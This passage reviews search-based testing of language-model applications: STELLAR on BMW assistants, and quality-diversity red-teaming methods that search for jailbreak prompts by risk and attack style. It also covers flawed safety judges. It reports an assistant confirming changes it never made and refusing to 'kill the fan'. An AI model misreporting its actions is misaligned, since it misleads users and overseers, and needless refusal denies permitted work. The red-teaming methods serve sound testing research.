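For a polite request for an Italian bar rated 4, the generator wrote "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4".

### What counts as a failure

In the safety tests, the judge gives each reply a score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), and the search minimises this score. With only one objective, NSGA-II has no trade-offs to make and works as an ordinary evolutionary search. After the search, the judge gives each reply a yes-or-no verdict, which determines whether the reply counts as a failure.

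The navigation tests have two objectives, both minimised. The first measures the quality of the wording:

f₁ = 0.55R + 0.3D + 0.15P

R is how relevant the reply is, D is how direct it is, and P is whether it offers a next step. The judge rates each on three levels. The second objective, f₂, compares the request with the venues the system returns, and gives the type of venue twice the weight of any other condition. A test is a failure if either score is below 0.75.

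This rule can fail a reply that recommends the right restaurant and pass one that recommends the wrong one. If the three levels count as 0, 0.5 and 1, a relevant but very wordy reply that offers a next step scores 0.55 + 0 + 0.15 = 0.70 and fails, even if the restaurant is exactly what the driver asked for. But if a driver asks for an Italian restaurant with a certain rating and gets a Chinese one with that rating, the venue type and rating match, so f₂ is at least (2 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.75 if it is a weighted average. The test then passes, although the paper itself gives this substitution as an example of a failure.

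Sorokin and colleagues compared several candidate judges with human ratings and chose GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the judge catches most failures and raises few false alarms. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.79 on 1,000 labelled question-answer pairs about safety and 0.71 on navigation. For navigation, ten people at BMW rated 30 question-answer pairs. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.62 on relevance and 0.69 on next steps, but only 0.43 on directness, so a judge can hardly be accurate about directness.

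### More failures than random testing

Sorokin and colleagues compared STELLAR with three other methods. Random testing draws feature lists at random. Four-way testing picks lists that together cover the combinations of values for any four features. ASTRAL, an earlier tool for safety tests, tries combinations of a smaller set of features without using the results to choose later tests.

In the safety tests, the share of STELLAR's requests that caused a failure ranged from 27% on GPT-5-Chat to 80% on Mistral 7B, a small open model, and averaged 2.2 times the share for the best rival method. In the navigation tests, the share ranged from 24% to 39% and averaged 2.5 times the rivals' share.

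The researchers sorted the failures of BMW's own navigation assistant into nine types and showed them to an expert with seven years of experience in testing such systems. The failures included returning a venue with the wrong rating, failing to find one that existed, and switching to German because of one odd word. The expert considered all nine types realistic, including two that were new to the expert. In one of these, the assistant misread part of the request as a venue's name, and in the other it showed the driver internal filter commands.

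The paper concludes that STELLAR is especially good at finding uncommon failures, but the evidence for this is mixed. STELLAR found 83% of the recorded failures of the first new type but only 60% of the second, and its share across all nine types ranged from 48% to 91%. The highest share was for failed calls to the assistant's server, which may have been unrelated to the wording of the requests.

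STELLAR's advantage was also smaller in the variety of failures it found than in their number. As in the SimFusion tests, the researchers measured variety by the share of clusters of similar failures that each method reached. On four of the six models in the safety tests, random testing found fewer failures than STELLAR but reached more clusters, for example 89% against 79% on DeepSeek-V3. On GPT-5-Chat, where failures were rarest, STELLAR was slightly ahead, with 98% against 96%.

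### Making variety an objective

Sorokin had also led the 2024 study in which random testing covered parking failures better than NSGA-II. In September 2026, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, added to STELLAR the same two DeepJanus methods that the 2024 study had tried. One is a further objective, the distance from a request x to the nearest request in an archive A of earlier failures:

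dist(A, x) = min dist(t, x), over all t in A

A small language model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have lists that are close together. The distance between two texts is the distance between their lists. STELLAR-D and STELLAR-DS also replace the worst tests in each generation. STELLAR-D draws the new tests at random, while STELLAR-DS draws a batch for each replacement and takes the test furthest from the archive.

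The study covers three kinds of application: safety tests of language models, navigation, and control of a car's windows, lights and heating. Navigation and car control each have an open-source system and a BMW one, which makes five systems. With eight language models in various combinations, there were 18 configurations and, according to the paper, over a million tests. (The reported 48 days of testing fit six two-hour runs per method and configuration. At the stated 900 tests per run, that would be about 520,000 tests.)

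The table gives the average number of failures per run, calculated from the published results, followed by the share of failure clusters covered.

| System | STELLAR | STELLAR-D | STELLAR-DS | Four-way | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 207 / 50% | 115 / 60% | 120 / 58% | 83 / 61% | 77 / 65% |
| Navigation, open-source | 136 / 75% | 89 / 84% | 91 / 86% | 48 / 85% | 50 / 82% |
| Navigation, BMW | 196 / 94% | 143 / 98% | 147 / 99% | 122 / 94% | 125 / 94% |
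| Car control, open-source | 90 / 47% | 56 / 47% | 50 / 50% | 57 / 28% | 25 / 54% |

On BMW's car-control system, every method covered 95% or 96% of the clusters. Guided search found significantly more failures than the other methods with one of the three language models, but not with the other two.

On the four systems in the table, the diversified searches found 25% to 44% fewer failures than STELLAR. The paper nevertheless calls the detection rates comparable in its conclusion and reports no significant difference in the safety tests. The lack of a significant difference is hard to believe for DeepSeek-V2-16B, on which STELLAR averaged 412 failures (standard deviation 50) and STELLAR-D averaged 230 (standard deviation 11).

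In return, STELLAR-DS covered more clusters than STELLAR on all five systems. On the two navigation systems, it also beat random and four-way testing on both failures and coverage, which is the best result for diversified search. Random testing had the highest coverage in the safety and open-source car-control tests. Average coverage over the five systems was 78% for both STELLAR-DS and random testing, and 72% for STELLAR.

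These coverage figures come from samples of equal size. For each configuration, the researchers took the smallest number of failures any method found and drew that many from every method. This compares the variety of failures fairly, but it can hide how many types a method found in total. Suppose one search finds 200 failures, 182 of one type and two each of nine others, and another finds 50 failures spread over eight types. A random sample of 50 from the first search contains only about five types on average, so the second search looks more varied, even though a tester who kept all 200 failures would have ten types. The study therefore shows that the diversified searches spread their failures more evenly, but not that they found more types in total.

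The measure may also favour these searches, because the clusters depend on distances between texts and the diversified searches are designed to maximise such distances. Since both versions use the new objective and replace weak tests, the study can't show whether the objective or the replacement matters more.

Another BMW expert reviewed clusters of failures from the company's car-control system running on GPT-5 and merged them into six types. Most often, the assistant carried out only part of a request. It also confirmed changes it hadn't made, and once refused to "kill the fan", probably because it took the phrase as malicious. The study doesn't report which search found which types. Some examples look more like unclear requests than faults. In one, the user asks the assistant to "turn" the headlights without saying on or off, and the test counts leaving them off as a failure.

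### Quality-diversity search

Sorokin and colleagues believe their tool is the first to make variety of failures an explicit objective in testing applications built on language models. Researchers who attack the models themselves had already made variety a goal, using a method called quality-diversity search.

In this method, each solution x has a quality f(x) and a behaviour b(x), which describes what kind of solution it is. For every behaviour b, the search looks for the best solution of that kind:

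maximise f(x) over x, subject to b(x) = b

The best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviours into a grid. Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, describe it as follows.

1. Create some random solutions and put each in the cell that matches its behaviour.
2. Pick a solution from the grid at random and vary it.
3. Measure the new solution's quality and behaviour.
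4. If its cell is empty, or holds a worse solution, put the new one there. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose a tester sorts prompts by the risk they involve and the style they use.

| Prompt | Risk | Style | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | fraud | role play | 0.9 |
| B | fraud | role play | 0.8 |
| C | fraud | slang | 0.6 |
| D | privacy | slang | 0.4 |

A grid of two risks by two styles keeps A, C and D, so its coverage is three cells out of four. Its QD-Score, the sum of the best quality in each cell, is 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.9. If harm were the only objective, A would dominate the other three. Adding style as a second objective wouldn't work, because slang is neither better nor worse than role play. The grid treats style as a category, so it keeps C and D despite their lower scores. But it discards B, even if B exploits a different fault from A.

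Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization*, show that the two approaches are nevertheless related. They spread many target behaviours bₘ, for example 10,000, over the range of possible behaviours, and give each its own objective to minimise:

vₘ(x) = −f(x) · exp( −‖bₘ − b(x)‖² / γ² )

where γ sets how quickly the value fades with distance. A solution of quality 0.8 scores −0.8 on a target that it matches exactly and −0.29 on a target at distance γ. A solution far from all the others is then on the Pareto front even if its quality is low, because it is the best available for the targets near it. As in MOS-Attack, the search looks for a small set of solutions that together do well on all the objectives.

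A tester can also combine the two approaches. *Multi-Objective Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2025) proposes an algorithm for problems where each cell holds a small Pareto set instead of one best solution.

### A grid of risks and attack styles

Red-teaming means searching for prompts that make a model give harmful answers. Rainbow Teaming, an early quality-diversity method for this, stores prompts in a grid organized by risk category and attack style. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), it takes a prompt from the grid, rewrites it for another cell, and keeps the new version if a judge finds the model's reply less safe than its reply to the prompt already in that cell.

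Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (QDRT), use 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, which gives 154 cells. They train four small language models to write the prompts, and each specialises in some of the styles. For a prompt x meant for risk c and style s, the reward is the average, over the target model's replies y, of

p(c | x, y) · p(s | x) · r(x, y)

Here r is the judge's probability that the reply is unsafe, and the other two factors are the probabilities that the attempt has the intended risk and style. If the three values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the reward is 0.36. A harmful reply therefore gets a low reward if the prompt belongs in a different cell.

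The table gives QD-Score and coverage on three models from 2024. REINFORCE trains one attacker on the harm score, while GFlowNets, another training method, encourages varied prompts without using the grid.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 / 40% | 53.2 / 66% | 60.0 / 46% |
| REINFORCE | 64.2 / 58% | 63.9 / 58% | 81.2 / 68% |
| GFlowNets | 80.2 / 74% | 77.0 / 75% | 101.3 / 80% |
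| QDRT | 102.2 / 96% | 93.9 / 98% | 130.2 / 98% |

QDRT has a higher QD-Score than GFlowNets throughout, but on Llama and Gemma the whole gain comes from filling more cells. The average harm score per filled cell (the QD-Score divided by the number of filled cells) is 0.69 for QDRT and 0.70 for GFlowNets on Llama, and 0.62 and 0.67 on Gemma. QDRT's average is higher only on Qwen, at 0.86 against 0.82.

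Coverage alone is a poor measure of success, because a prompt fills a cell even if the model's reply is safe. The ordinary benchmark prompts used as a starting point covered 12% of the grid on Gemma, but their average harm score was only about 0.12.

### Who draws the grid

QDRT's reward depends on the same categories that define coverage, while its rivals' rewards don't, so much of its lead in coverage is expected. To check whether the result depended on one judge's style labels, Wang, Xue and colleagues had a different language model relabel the styles. QDRT still came first on all three models, with QD-Scores of 96.2, 91.9 and 117.4. But the check used the same 11 styles, and the researchers leave tests with other lists to future work.

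The share of cells filled also depends on the number of categories. If an archive of 151 prompts fills 98% of the 154 cells, and a tester then splits every style in two, the same prompts fill at most 49% of the new grid. *Multi-objective Analysis of MAP-Elites Performance* (2018) raises a related problem with the QD-Score, which combines quality and variety into one number and so hides the balance between them. For example, 50 cells with a score of 1 each and 100 cells with a score of 0.5 each give the same total.

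A test that fills every cell in a grid of risks and styles can still miss whole kinds of failure. Such a grid has no cell for an assistant that confirms a change it never made, and BMW's testers recognised that type only after reading the replies. Two cells may also contain the same fault, for example if slang and misspellings get past a model's safeguards for the same reason. Schwinn and colleagues noted in early 2025 that people were still better than automated attacks at getting past these safeguards, and a person isn't restricted to a fixed list of styles.

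Searches without a grid don't need a list of categories, but they still require a choice of how to measure difference. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts by similarity during the search, so its similarity measure determines which prompts count as different. STELLAR-D's measure of distance between texts has the same effect.

### Judges that a search can fool

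A search that tries to get a high harm score from a judge can succeed either by finding harmful replies or by finding harmless ones that the judge gets wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measures how often the second happens. The researchers attacked four open models and collected 6,642 replies that one judge had marked as harmful. People then rated them. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of the replies, or 22%, were harmful. (The text attaches the two percentages the wrong way round.)

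The researchers then tested four other judges on an even mix of harmful and harmless replies. The judges were right only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. All the replies had already fooled or convinced one judge, so they were probably harder to classify than average, and the four judges would probably do better on ordinary replies. But a search's archive consists of this harder kind. One of the four judges was Llama Guard 3, which also supplied the harm scores for QDRT. Wang, Xue and colleagues kept those scores fixed when they relabelled the styles, so there is no independent check on how harmful QDRT's results are.

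Errors like these can reverse a ranking of attacks. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and counts as successful if the judge marks any reply as harmful. Even a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 would flag about ten in 10,000 harmless replies. On one small model, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that were truly harmful.

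They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request. If a share p of flagged replies is truly harmful and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of N is harmful is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.22, this is 22% for one reply and 92% for ten. The errors may well not be independent, though, since a judge that misjudges one reply to a request may also misjudge similar replies. Using several judges doesn't solve the problem, because on some requests almost all the judges agreed and were still wrong.

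The definition of success can matter as much as the judge. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) applied MAP-Elites to four generations of Google's open Gemma models. The paper's first version counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, a practice that Rando and colleagues criticise. The revised version also requires the judge to find the reply harmful.

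| Model | Not a refusal | Not a refusal, and harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 59.4% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 2 | 45.5% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 68.7% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 33.9% | 12.3% |

The order of the models stayed the same, but the rates fell by half or more. The copyright success rate fell from 100% on every model to between 16% and 34%. A larger judge checked 46 of the replies that the first judge had rated harmful, and rated 34 of them harmful too. For copyright, it did so for only 5 of 10. The search results also varied a lot between runs. On Gemma 4, the copyright rate was 2.8% in two runs and 69.4% in the third.

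A judge's accuracy also varies between the cells of a grid. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. QDRT's grid has a category for each, so its scores for specialised advice are probably less reliable than those for violent crimes. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that the share of harmful replies a judge missed could rise by 24 percentage points when only the style of the replies changed.

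Giving the judge a more precise definition of harm may not correct this. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when the definition differed from what they already treated as unsafe. A company with unusual rules for its assistant may therefore get verdicts based on the judge's rules instead of the company's.

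In the STELLAR safety tests, GPT-4o-mini both guides the search and decides what counts as a failure, so a reply that it misreads can steer the search and also add to its failure count. Random testing found 21 failures per run on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, out of about 900 tests. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe replies, about nine of those 21 would be false. Neither paper has people check the failures that the search returned in these tests. Some of the tested models also came from the judge's developer, OpenAI, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that judges may favour replies from related models.

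When an application's actions can be checked directly, a tester can rely less on a judge. In the car-control tests, a program compares the final state of the windows, lights and heating with the state the request was meant to call for. This comparison is reliable only if the request expresses that state correctly, which the generator managed only 96% of the time. At that rate, about 36 requests in a run of 900 tests would be wrong, while random testing of the open-source system recorded only 16 to 40 failures per run. Even if only some of the faulty requests were counted as failures of the assistant, they could make up a large part of the total.
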